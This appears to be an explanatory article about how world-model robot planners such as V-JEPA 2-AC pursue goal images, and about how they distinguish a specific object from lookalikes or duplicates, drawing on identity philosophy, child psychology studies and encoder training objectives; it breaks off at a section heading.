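# Specific objects versus object categories in visual goals for world-model agents

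## Visual goals and how a world-model agent pursues them

A visual goal is an instruction in the form of a picture. For example, a person can give a robot a photograph of a mug on a tray instead of typing "put the mug on the tray", and the robot acts until its camera shows much the same scene. Engineers call the photograph a goal image. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, defines a goal image as a picture of the desired scene after the robot has finished, and argues that it is useful because it replaces an ambiguous instruction with an explicit, geometric target.

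A goal can call for one particular object or for any object of a certain kind. Someone who wants water can use any clean glass, but someone locked out of a house needs the key to that house. Words can express the difference ("my mug", "a mug"), but a photograph of a mug always shows a particular mug, whether or not the user cares which. This ambiguity matters most for robots that plan by comparing pictures inside a neural network. Such a robot can treat two mugs as different only if the network has kept some information that differs between them.

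Suppose a user gives a robot a goal image that shows the user's own mug on a tray. That mug is at the back of a table, and a second mug of the same size and colour stands closer to the robot. The second mug has a slightly different pattern and lacks the chip in the first mug's rim. It is a lookalike, meaning a different object of the same category that resembles the target but that a person could still tell apart from it by sight. The robot puts the nearer mug on the tray and stops. It has failed if the user wanted their own mug rather than any similar one. Whether it could have done better depends on how it turns images into plans.

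### From pictures to distances

Comparing two camera frames pixel by pixel works badly, because thousands of pixels can change when the mug moves a centimetre or a cloud crosses the sun, even though nothing of interest has happened. These robots therefore pass each frame through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a video into a list of numbers called an embedding, or in many papers a latent. The encoder is trained to give similar embeddings to frames with similar content, and what counts as similar depends on what the training rewards. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025), the announcement of a video model that Meta built partly for robots, describes the model's embeddings as capturing "useful semantic information" about the observed world. That phrase doesn't specify what the information is useful for, which is the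 main question for the two mugs.

The robot version of V-JEPA 2 turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into an embedding of about 360,000 numbers, with 1,408 for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid.

Once two frames have become two lists of numbers, a program can measure how far apart they lie. Any such measurement is a latent distance. The simplest, called L1 distance, adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. Another common choice is cosine similarity, which looks only at the direction in which two lists point:

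$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Choosing between cosine similarity and L1 distance can change which of two embeddings counts as closer to a third. For a toy embedding (3, 4), cosine similarity ranks (6, 8) closer, with a score of 1, than (4, 3), which scores 0.96. L1 distance ranks (4, 3) closer, because it is 2 away and (6, 8) is 7 away.

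The last part is the world model. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) defines it as a learned model of how an environment changes, which an agent can run forward to predict future states and to plan. A latent world model takes the embedding of the current view and a proposed arm movement, and predicts the embedding of the resulting view without generating an image.

### How V-JEPA 2-AC plans

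Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built such a system and tested it on real robot arms. They first trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, a predictor with about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of robot-arm video with no labels for the task or for success. The predictor received the embeddings of past frames, the arm's position and the arm's next movement, and learned to output the embedding of the next frame. Its loss was the L1 distance between the predicted and true embeddings. The team calls the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

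In the mug-and-tray case, with the settings that the team used on its robots, planning runs like this:

1. The encoder turns the camera's present view of the table into one embedding and the goal image into another.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate movements at random. Each one specifies a change in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of the gripper, and none moves the hand more than about 13 centimetres.
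3. For every candidate, the predictor computes the embedding of the view that the movement should produce.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the L1 distance between that predicted embedding and the embedding of the goal image. Lower is better.
5. It keeps the ten best candidates, centres a new random draw on them and repeats the scoring, for ten rounds in all. Engineers call this search the cross-entropy method.
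6. The arm carries out the winning movement, the camera takes a new frame, and the process starts again.

Assran and colleagues write the score as an "energy" that the planner minimises:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T})=\big\|P(\hat a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\big\|_1$$

Here $z_k$ is the embedding of the current view, $s_k$ the state of the arm, $z_g$ the embedding of the goal image, and $P$ the predictor's output after a sequence of $T$ movements. The general term for such a number is the goal cost. When $T$ is larger than 1, the robot executes only the first movement of the best sequence, then plans again. In the published trials $T$ was 1, and each decision took 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

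The formula has no term for "mug" or "the user's", so any information about which object is which must reach the planner through $z_g$ and the predicted embedding. Assran and colleagues make the general point that what the encoder leaves out of its embeddings limits what the world model can do. If the encoder gives the two mugs nearly the same embedding, neither a better predictor nor a longer search will separate them.

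Looking only one movement ahead also causes a more ordinary problem. To put a mug on a tray, the arm must first move, empty, to the mug, which does little to make the view resemble a picture of a mug on a tray. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured the effect of limited lookahead on simulated manipulation tasks. They used a planner that searched five steps ahead and replaced the learned world model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. When the target is more steps away than the planner searches, good and bad movements can end up about equally far from it, so the score no longer separates them.

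Assran and colleagues avoided the difficulty by splitting the task into stages. For picking up and placing an object, they supplied three goal images: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching automatically.

These sub-goal images also help identify the object, but only by its location. In the mug example, the first image would show the gripper closed on the user's mug at the back of the table. The arm takes up far more of the frame than the mug's pattern, so the surest way to lower the cost is to move the gripper to that spot. The robot would therefore probably take the right mug if nobody had moved it, but the lookalike if someone had swapped the two mugs after the photograph was taken.

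### What the robot trials measured

The team tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, the team also tested Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations and accepts goal images too.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
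| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Meta summarized the pick-and-place rows as a success rate of 65% to 80%. Each laboratory's figure comes from ten trials, so one lucky grasp raises it by ten percentage points, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The box results are also odd because picking up and placing the box has a much higher success rate than picking it up alone, even though the robot must pick up the box to place it. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the advantage over Octo on the cup is too large for these problems to explain.

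The bigger limitation for the user with two mugs is that Assran and colleagues describe no trial with a second, similar cup on the table. They attribute the differences in results between objects to grip, since the fingers can miss the rim of the cup or fail to open wide enough for the box. The figures are evidence that a planner can move an object by reducing a latent distance, but they don't show which object it would move if two similar ones were present.

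Later work has improved object handling. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20-point gain in grasping over V-JEPA 2-AC with a new encoder. Zholus and colleagues dropped the sub-goals and used a single goal image. Their largest model reached 67% on grasping and 27% on pick-and-place, over 30 episodes each. They made each goal image on the robot itself and positioned the object by hand, so the image presumably showed the same object that the robot then had to move. This is a sensible way to test control, but it leaves out cases where the pictured object differs from the one on the table.

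### Four families of encoder

The planning loop can use different encoders. Alrasheed and colleagues ran the same predictor design on five frozen encoders and found that the choice of encoder affected both how far ahead the planner could usefully aim and how often it succeeded. Encoders differ in architecture and training data, but researchers usually group them by the task used to train them. Four such tasks account for most encoders in this field.

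Meta trains its DINO encoders by self-distillation, which needs no labels. The training program crops and recolours one image in different ways to make several versions. One copy of the network (the "student") learns to match the output that a slowly changing second copy (the "teacher") gives for a different version.

Image-text training uses captioned pictures to teach a network to place each picture's embedding near that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP does this by comparing many pictures and captions at once, while Google's SigLIP classifies each picture-caption pair separately as a match or not.

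Masked reconstruction hides much of an image and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. The masked autoencoder (MAE) is the standard example, and VideoMAEv2 applies the method to video.

Joint-embedding prediction, the "JEPA" in V-JEPA, also hides part of the input, but the network predicts the embedding of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Assran and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a network can ignore unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. However, it may also ignore a chip in the rim of a mug for much the same reason.

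### This mug or a mug

Researchers disagree about how much a goal image specifies. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022), which studies robots that search a building for an object shown in a photograph, treats the image as specifying one particular object, so a photograph of a couch refers only to that couch. The paper cautions that objects with a generic appearance can be identified only by their surroundings, since a close-up of a toilet could show almost any toilet. It also recommends goal images in which a single object dominates, so that it is clear which object is the goal.

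*RT-Trajectory* (2023) regards goal images as over-specified because they fix every pixel of the final scene, including background irrelevant to the task. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing robots that tidy rooms, argues instead that a goal image may specify too little. An object outside the frame could be anywhere, and a picture is a poor way to require that one object be inside another.

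Both complaints apply to the photograph of the mug on the tray. It shows the lighting, the angle of the handle, a crease in the tablecloth and the chip in the rim. The user almost certainly does not care about the crease, but whether the chip matters depends on why they took the photograph. If they only wanted to show where mugs go, the chip matters no more than the crease. If the mug was a present from a grandmother, the chip may be the only detail that matters, because it distinguishes this mug from the other one. The planner's score adds up differences across the whole frame without accounting for the user's reasons.

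The rest of the table is an unreliable guide to which mug to move. If the lookalike was already in place when the user took the photograph, moving the wrong mug leaves a gap where the photograph shows a mug, which raises the planner's cost. If the lookalike was added later, the photograph shows one mug but the table holds two, so either choice leaves an extra mug that is not in the goal image. The planner then has little basis for choosing except the differences between the mugs themselves, to the extent that the encoder has preserved them. The photograph also does not show whether the user wanted that specific mug or any mug.

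## Deciding what counts as the same object

"The same mug" has more than one meaning. If the user's mug breaks and a friend buys another from the same shop, the user has the same mug again in one sense, but in another sense that mug has gone for good. A goal that concerns a particular object can carry any of three requirements:

- Same product: any object of the same make and model will do, such as the replacement from the shop.
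- Same marks: the object must show the visible details that set the target apart from its lookalikes, such as the chip in the rim. A perfect copy, chip included, would do.
- Same physical thing: the object must be the very one the user means. A perfect copy would not do, even if nobody could see a difference.

If an actor drinks from a chipped mug in one shot of a film, the mug in the next shot must have the same chip in the same place, but the crew can use a copy. Someone who wants back a present from their grandmother needs the same physical object.

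These requirements can't be ranked simply by strictness, because an object can change its appearance and still be the same object. If the grandmother's mug lost another piece of its rim last week, it no longer matches an older photograph, but it is still the mug the user wants.

### Being alike and being one and the same

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "same." Things are qualitatively identical when they are exactly alike, as two new coins nearly are. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, which would be counted once. Qualitative identity in a few visible respects satisfies the same-marks requirement, but only numerical identity satisfies the same-physical-thing requirement.

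There is an old dispute about whether complete likeness guarantees numerical identity. The principle that it does has the name "identity of indiscernibles", which the University of San Diego's *Identity of Indiscernibles*, a teaching handout, writes in symbols much like these:

$$\forall F\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Fy)\;\rightarrow\;x=y$$

The principle of the identity of indiscernibles states that if $x$ and $y$ share every property $F$, then they are one thing. *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952), the best-known attack on the principle, is a dialogue between a defender, A, and a critic, B. A points out that $a$ has the property of being identical with $a$, which nothing else can have. B replies that this only repeats, in longer words, that $a$ and $b$ are different. B then describes a universe containing only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across, with the same temperature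 and colour. There are two spheres even though each has every quality of the other and stands in the same relations, including being some distance from a sphere just like itself.

A objects that nobody could verify such a difference, and suggests that a visitor could name one of the spheres. B accepts that a visitor could see one sphere on the left, or put a red mark on it, but answers that the visitor would then have added something to the universe. B also argues that people can sometimes establish that there are two things without knowing which is which. For example, two similar magnetic poles close together produce a field that shows there are two. A leaves unconvinced.

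A robot's user doesn't have to settle this argument, because two mugs on a real table always differ in where they are and where they have been, so even A would count them as two. But the principle concerns all properties, and a camera records only a few, so matching mugs in a cupboard can look the same and still be different objects. B's point about the magnetic poles also applies to them, because a single photograph can show that there are two mugs without showing which one came from the grandmother.

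A rival account would suit a planner better. Decock (2018), in *Cognitive Metaphysics*, argues that in everyday use "identity" often means "high similarity in all relevant respects". On this view, people compare things in several mental spaces, such as colour and shape, and call them identical when the distance is small enough in every space that matters at the time. This is close to an embedding with a distance threshold. Decock applies the account to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until none of the original wood is left, and concludes that whether it is still the same ship depends on which respects matter to the person asking.

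The account fits the same-product and same-marks requirements well, but it can't replace numerical identity. If the mug in a January photograph is the mug in a June photograph, and the June mug is the one on the table now, then the January mug is the one on the table. Similarity doesn't always carry over this way. Suppose two views match when they are less than 1 apart, and slow wear puts the January, June and current views at 0, 0.8 and 1.6 along a line. The January view matches the June view, and the June view matches the current one, but the January view doesn't match the current one.

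People also give a lot of weight to an object's path. Decock describes experiments in which an object enters a tunnel and comes out looking different. Observers tend to see one object that has changed if it emerges at the time expected from its speed, and two objects if it emerges late. Watching an object continuously can therefore provide evidence of identity that comparing two pictures misses.

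### The duplicating machine

Psychologists have tested whether people want the same physical thing even when they believe that a copy is perfect. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) compared the objects that three- to six-year-olds sleep with every night to ordinary toys. The experimenters showed the children a machine that *Essentialism* (Hood, 2012) describes as two boxes with wires and lights. An experimenter put an object in one box and switched that box on, and a few seconds later the other box seemed to start by itself. Both boxes then turned out to hold the same kind of object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen had slipped in the second object.

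The children did not object to copies of ordinary toys. Glenn (2010), in *Significant Objects Meme (18)*, quotes a Wired article reporting that a sample of 43 children chose the duplicate toy 62% of the time. The result reversed when the object was a special blanket or soft toy. *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017), a blog post from Women's Health Today, reports that four strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy their object, and that 13 of the 18 who agreed rejected the substitute. The experimenters had no real copy of a child's own blanket to offer, so the test relied on the children believing that the machine had made one.

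There were only 18 children, and if all of them had chosen at random, 13 or more would have rejected the copy about 5% of the time. The contrast with ordinary toys makes the result more convincing, but a child might also have suspected that the machine had copied an old blanket badly.

The second study partly answers that suspicion. Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of precious metal or that it had once belonged to the Queen. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, an announcement of the research, the children valued a silver goblet and its copy equally, but valued the Queen's goblet above any copy. They thought the machine could not copy the goblet's past, since if they had simply distrusted the machine, they should have valued the silver copy less too.

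Hood explains such preferences by a belief that a hidden essence makes an object irreplaceable. He adds that essences are psychological constructs, not real properties. A goal only has to refer to an object's history, not to an essence. That history is real but often invisible. *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects* gives the example of Kurt Cobain's guitar, which looks like other guitars of the same make and model.

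People also differ in how much importance they attach to an object's history. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* compared respondents in the United States and India. The Americans gave a celebrity's sweater a mean value of 78.5 and an identical duplicate 28.6, while the Indian respondents gave 59.9 and 49.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups valued a real moon rock well above a duplicate. An engineer therefore can't expect a fixed requirement for each type of object to suit every user.

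### A mug, a person and a key

Suppose the rim of the user's mug was chipped after the goal photograph was taken, and an undamaged mug from the same set now stands next to it. A planner that compares images favors the undamaged mug because it matches the photograph better. The more accurately the encoder represents the rim, the stronger this preference becomes, so a user who wants the same physical mug will get the wrong one.

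A small chip clearly doesn't turn one mug into another, but larger changes are harder to judge. In the Social Science Bites interview *Bruce Hood on the Supernatural* (2014), Hood suggests that people feel an object keeps its identity through gradual change but loses it through sudden change. The kind of object also matters. In *Infants' metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) give the example of a car that goes through a crusher. The metal follows an unbroken path through space, but the car no longer exists. Similarly, a mug survives a chip and perhaps a glued handle, but a heap of fragments from the right mug on the tray would not meet the goal.

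Goals involving people almost always call for a specific individual. People change clothes, so a robot delivering a letter to someone should ignore that person's coat, even though the coat may fill more of the picture than the face. The closest thing to a same-product goal is a request for anyone in a certain role, such as "give this form to a nurse", and in that case the uniform may be useful evidence.

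Identical twins present the opposite difficulty. They are qualitatively similar but numerically two, as B holds in Black's dialogue. At close range twins are usually lookalikes, because one has a scar or a mole that the other lacks, but across a room they may be duplicates on camera. Unlike a mug, a person also has memories that can help identify them. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom pretended to duplicate a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought that the copy had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. A robot can use this difference between body and memory to tell twins apart, by asking one for a name or for something that only the intended person knows.

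The requirement depends on what the user is trying to do. For someone locked out of a house, a copied key is as good as the original because it has the same cuts and turns the same lock. This is a same-product goal, but "product" must include the cuts, because two keys from one manufacturer can look almost alike and open different doors.

Suppose a neighbour lent the user a key and wants it back. A copy opens the same door, but it isn't the key the neighbour lent, and trying it in the lock won't reveal the difference. If the neighbour only wants to be able to get in, a copy is enough. If the neighbour wants to be sure that nobody else can get in, returning the original isn't enough while the user keeps a copy. Asking why someone wants an object back can show that a substitute will do, or that the goal is something other than getting the object back.

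### Why no image encoder can separate duplicates

For the lent key and its copy, there is a limit that no improvement in encoders can remove. Call the lent key $a$ and the copy $b$, and suppose that they are duplicates, so that no available image can tell them apart. Let $x(a,v)$ be the image of key $a$ under viewing conditions $v$, which include its position, the light and the camera. The argument then has these steps:

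1. An encoder $f$ is a function of the image. If two images are equal, their embeddings are equal.
2. Duplicates give equal images under equal conditions: $x(a,v)=x(b,v)$ for every $v$.
3. Therefore they have equal embeddings: $f(x(a,v))=f(x(b,v))$.
4. The distance from each embedding to the goal's embedding $z_g$ is therefore also equal:

$$\|f(x(a,v))-z_g\|_1=\|f(x(b,v))-z_g\|_1$$

5. A planner that receives nothing but these embeddings has no basis for choosing $a$ over $b$. With $n$ equally likely candidates, it picks the right one with probability $1/n$.

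The argument holds for every $f$, including one learned with more training data or a larger network. Lookalikes, however, give different images, so an encoder that merges them discards a difference that another encoder might keep.

Someone could object to step 2 that no two photographs are ever equal, because camera sensors add random noise. The noise makes two photographs of the same key differ as well, so it gives no help. A more careful version of the premise is that either key is equally likely to produce any given image $x$. Bayes' rule then shows what the image contributes:

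$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

For duplicates, the first fraction on the right equals 1, so looking at the key doesn't change the odds that it is the lent one.

A better objection is that step 2 depends on which images are available. If a camera frame is 256 pixels wide and covers half a metre of table, each pixel spans about two millimetres, and a two-millimetre chip can blend into its surroundings. If the camera moves closer, so that the frame covers ten centimetres, the same chip is about five pixels wide. Two objects that were duplicates in the wider view are then only lookalikes. A closer view, or a view of the underside, is therefore worth trying before concluding that images can't distinguish the objects.

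A photograph also shows an object's surroundings, so an encoder can record that one key hangs on the left hook and the other on the right. But if someone swaps the two identical keys, the photograph will look the same. It will show a key on each hook, just as Black's visitor would see two spheres, but not which key the neighbour lent.

### Evidence that can separate them

The missing evidence can come from location, history or a tag. Suppose the user hung the lent key on the left hook this morning and thinks there is a one in ten chance that somebody has since swapped the keys. The odds are then 9 to 1 that the key on the left hook is the lent one. The camera can find the left hook, and the user knows which key was hung there. Location is easy to check, but it is less reliable when somebody may have moved things unobserved.

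A continuous record of an object's movements can establish that it is the same object, but in ordinary life such records often have gaps. Van de Walle and colleagues, in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, give the example of a cup that someone sees on the table in the morning and again in the evening. Adults who don't know what happened in between rely on the kind of object it is and its properties. A robot with a photograph from last week must do the same, but kind and properties don't distinguish between duplicates.

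A tag is a mark added to make two identical things different. A dab of paint on the lent key serves the same purpose as the red mark on Black's sphere. The paint turns the duplicate into a lookalike, so an image encoder can distinguish the keys if it preserves the paint. A radio tag inside a key fob needs a reader instead of a camera. Either kind of tag identifies the key only if it stays attached and nobody copies it.

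Marks left by handling can also help identify a specific object. *Children Seek Historical Traces of Owned Objects* (2016) reports five studies with 169 children aged three to five and 97 college students. Both groups looked for concealed traces of an object's past to identify the one that somebody owned.

Not every goal needs such evidence:

| Goal | Requirement | Would a duplicate do? | Evidence that can settle it |
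|---|---|---|---|
| Open the front door | Same product, including the cuts | Yes | A close view of the cuts, or the lock itself |
| Put the chipped mug back in the film scene | Same marks | Yes | Images |
| Bring the grandmother's mug, with only lookalikes in the house | Same physical thing | No | Images that show its marks |
| Return the lent key, with copies in the same drawer | Same physical thing | No | Location, history or a tag |
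| Give medicine to one of two twins who look alike to the camera | Same person | No | A wristband, or an answer from the person |

Images are enough to identify the grandmother's mug because the house contains no duplicate. The marks are only evidence of its identity, and they would stop being good evidence if somebody brought home a perfect copy. Some image-search benchmarks count all copies of a product as one instance, so a high score on them may be no evidence that an agent can achieve the last three goals.

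### Stating the requirement

The user usually has to state the requirement, because the same action or photograph can fit several requirements. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, point out that someone reaching for a toothbrush at a sink probably wants that toothbrush, while someone making the same reach in a shop would accept any of the same type. Adults use the setting to tell these two goals apart.

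Spaepen and Spelke tested how 12-month-old infants interpret a person's reach for an object. In one experiment, 16 infants watched a person reach repeatedly for either a doll or a truck. The experimenters then replaced both toys with a different doll and a different truck. The infants looked longer when the person reached for the toy from the other category. When the choice was between two dolls or two trucks, they looked equally long at either reach. Looking time is an indirect measure, but these results suggest that the infants started by assuming the person wanted any doll, or any truck. An agent should not make the same kind of assumption when someone asks for a grandmother's mug.

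A few questions are enough to settle the requirement before the robot moves:

1. Would a new one of the same make do? If so, the goal is for the same product. Write down any feature that the replacement must share, such as the cuts of a key.
2. If not, would a perfect copy do, even if the user knew that it was a copy? Hood puts this question to people about their wedding rings, and most happily married people refuse the exchange. If the answer is yes, list the marks that the object must show. If it is no, the goal is for the same physical thing.
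3. For the same physical thing, could there be a duplicate within the robot's reach? If there could, name the location, record or tag that will separate them.
4. What may have changed since the photograph? List the changes that the robot should accept, such as new damage or different clothes.
5. What should the robot do if two candidates still fit? Where a mistake would matter, it should stop and ask.

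For the mug with the older photograph, the answers might be: "I mean the same physical mug as in the picture. Its rim has chipped since then, so an undamaged mug is the wrong one. If two damaged mugs fit, ask me before moving either."

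## Choosing an encoder that keeps different objects apart

Images can identify the grandmother's mug only if the encoder preserves the marks that distinguish it, such as the chip and the pattern. An encoder merges two objects when it places them as close together in embedding space as two views of one object. How often it merges objects depends largely on its training task. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors, so if a detail never helps reduce the loss, the encoder preserves it only by chance.

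### Every photograph its own class

DINO uses augmentation training, which rewards a network for treating altered versions of the same photograph alike. Contrastive methods also push the embeddings of different photographs apart. Both approaches treat each photograph, rather than each object, as its own class.

The training treats each photograph as its own class, so it does not pull together the embeddings of two photographs of the user's mug in different kitchens. But if a single photograph shows both mugs, one random crop may contain the user's mug and another the lookalike, and the training pulls their embeddings together. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026) argue in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* that this forced agreement leads each patch of the image to encode the surrounding scene instead of the object at that spot.

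*Beyond Instance Consistency* (2025) tested how little the two crops need to have in common. Non-overlapping crops, object crops paired with background crops, and even pairs of background crops all led to better classification and object detection than the default crops. The paper attributes this to the backdrop, camera angle and general colour style that crops of one photograph still share. A high classification score is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has learned much about particular objects.

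Randomly recolouring crops during training teaches the network to ignore some of the colour difference between two mugs. But recolouring and cropping don't replace one printed pattern with another, so they don't directly train the network to ignore the pattern.

### Captions and class labels

Image-text training gives an encoder little reason to separate objects that share a caption. CLIP's training raises the probability that a picture goes with its own caption:

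$$p_i=\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{u_i\cdot t_k/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$, $t_k$ is the embedding of caption $k$, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. Suppose picture 1 shows the user's mug, picture 2 shows the lookalike, and both have the caption "a blue mug on a table". Then $t_1=t_2$, so the two captions receive equal probability and $p_1$ can't exceed one half wherever the encoder puts $u_1$. The same embedding is best for both mugs. SigLIP's pair-by-pair version has the same limit, because both mugs still have the same caption. A caption such as "mug with a chipped rim" would reward encoding the chip, but most captions are less detailed.

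Class labels can create a stronger pressure. Supervised contrastive training pulls together all pictures with the same label and pushes the rest away. Its loss for picture $i$ is:

$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{y_i\cdot y_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{y_i\cdot y_a/\tau}}$$

The embeddings $y$ all have length 1, and $P_i$ is the set of other pictures that share the label of picture $i$. If the label is "mug", that set contains every other mug. To see where this leads, let picture $i$ have the same similarity $s$ to each of its $n$ fellow mugs, and let $R$ be the part of the sum that comes from pictures with other labels. The loss then simplifies to:

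$$\ell_i=\log\left(n+R\,e^{-s/\tau}\right)$$

With $R$ fixed, the loss falls as $s$ rises and is lowest at $s=1$, where the embeddings coincide. This minimum puts all mugs at a single point. Real training stops short of it, but every step towards it removes differences between mugs.

The same formula can also separate one mug from another if the label names the particular object instead of its category. The other mugs then move from $P_i$ into $R$, and the loss rewards distance from them. Geusen and Konukoglu use the formula this way within single photographs, labeling each patch with the object it shows.

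### A small model of joint-embedding prediction

A masked autoencoder is trained to predict the hidden pixels of an image, which are fixed, so it makes an error if it can't predict whether the hidden part of a rim has a chip. In joint-embedding prediction, the target is the output of an encoder, so training can make the target easier to predict by leaving the chip out of that output.

As a small model, suppose the encoder describes the hidden part of a mug with two numbers, $g$ and $a\,m$. The visible context, such as the curve of the rim, reveals $g$. In the second number, $m$ is the identifying mark (1 for a chip, −1 for no chip) and $a\ge 0$ is how strongly the encoder represents it. A predictor receives only the context and outputs guesses $\hat g$ and $q$.

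1. The expected squared error is $\mathbb{E}[(g-\hat g)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(a m-q)^2]$.
2. The context reveals $g$, so the predictor can reduce the first term to zero.
3. If the context reveals nothing about $m$, the best guess is the average, $q=a\,\mathbb{E}[m]$.
4. The loss that remains is

$$L(a)=a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

5. This is smallest at $a=0$, so dropping the mark lowers the loss.

If half of all mugs have a chip, the variance is 1. The loss is then 1 at $a=1$, a quarter at $a=\tfrac12$ and zero at $a=0$. Two mugs that share $g$ but differ in $m$ have embeddings $2a$ apart, so reducing $a$ lowers the loss but also brings the embeddings closer together, until they are identical at $a=0$.

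The result changes if an earlier frame shows the rim. The predictor can then output $q=a\,m$ exactly, so the error is zero for every value of $a$ and dropping the mark no longer reduces the loss. If the context indicates the mark correctly with probability $p$, the remaining loss is $4p(1-p)\,a^2$, or $0.36a^2$ when $p=0.9$.

Pendharkar (2026) ran an experiment close to this model in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. The images were 12 by 12 pixels, with a predictable moving background and a 3-by-3 corner patch that took one of two values at random in every frame. After training, a simple classifier could identify the patch's value from the embedding 100% of the time when the encoder was trained by reconstruction, but 51% of the time when it was trained by joint-embedding prediction, which is no better than guessing. Increasing the embedding from 16 numbers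 to 1,024 raised this to 56%, so lack of room was not the cause. When Pendharkar made the patch more likely to keep its value from one frame to the next, the encoder began to retain it.

### How far this applies to V-JEPA

Unlike Pendharkar's patch, the chip in a mug doesn't change at random between frames. V-JEPA's training also differs from the small model's in several ways.

V-JEPA uses the L1 distance instead of squared error. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) shows that the best prediction is then the median of the possible targets. In the example with chips on half of all mugs, the remaining loss becomes $a$ instead of $a^2$. It is still lowest at $a=0$, but the pressure to reduce $a$ no longer weakens as $a$ shrinks.

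A bigger difference is the stop-gradient. In V-JEPA 2, as Assran and colleagues describe it, the targets come from a second copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first, and training sends no gradients through that copy. A training step therefore can't shrink $a$ in the target directly. The mark could still fade indirectly, if the first encoder stops representing it and the copy follows. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* argues that the encoder must capture as much of the video as possible, since more information about the visible part leaves less error on the hidden part. That pressure protects a visible mark only if the mark helps to predict something hidden.

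Some other joint-embedding systems add an anti-collapse term, which forces the embeddings to spread out so that the network can't give every input the same one. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) prove that with such a term and limited room in the embedding, ideal training keeps the set of features whose present values give the most information about the set's own next values. An unpredictable feature can belong to that set if it helps to predict others. In their example, a traffic light's next colour may be random, but its present colour helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop. A name painted on a mug could be kept for the same reason if it helps to predict whose hand will pick the mug up.

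Levy and colleagues tested this on collages of two small pictures and a two-colour light. At each step one picture changed, and the light's colour determined which one with a probability the team could adjust. The higher that probability, the better a classifier could read the light from the embedding, even though the light's next colour stayed random. In another test, strengthening the link between one pair of pictures made the embedding retain less of a second, unrelated pair. So whether an embedding retains a chip may depend on what else is in the videos. However, the embeddings in these tests had only three numbers, and V-JEPA 2 relies on the stop-gradient instead of the term the proof assumes.

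Video should help in principle, because a mug's pattern stays the same throughout a clip and differs between clips. According to *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026), contrastive prediction favours such content because its persistence makes the future easy to predict and its variation between clips helps to tell them apart. But the tablecloth, the lighting and the camera also stay the same, and they usually fill more of the frame than the pattern does. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested networks on videos of a moving dot on a noisy background. The joint-embedding methods captured the dot's position when the noise changed every frame but failed when it stayed fixed, probably because they encoded the noise instead. *H-JEPA* (2026) calls the extreme case slow-feature collapse, in which the embedding stays constant within each episode. Such an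 encoder might preserve the mug's pattern, but it would be useless to a planner that needs to know where the mug is.

The masks determine how much of this help an encoder gets. V-JEPA's training hides random blocks of space and time. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) points out that the loss measures prediction of the future only when the visible part consists of the first frames. If a block hides the chip in one frame, the chip is still predictable if the mug turns to show it in another, but not if the blocks cover it for the whole clip. About a quarter of V-JEPA 2's training samples are single photographs repeated for 16 frames, so no object in them turns to show its other side.

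V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor can carry a mark forward from earlier frames, but only if the frozen encoder recorded it.

### Separating two objects in one photograph

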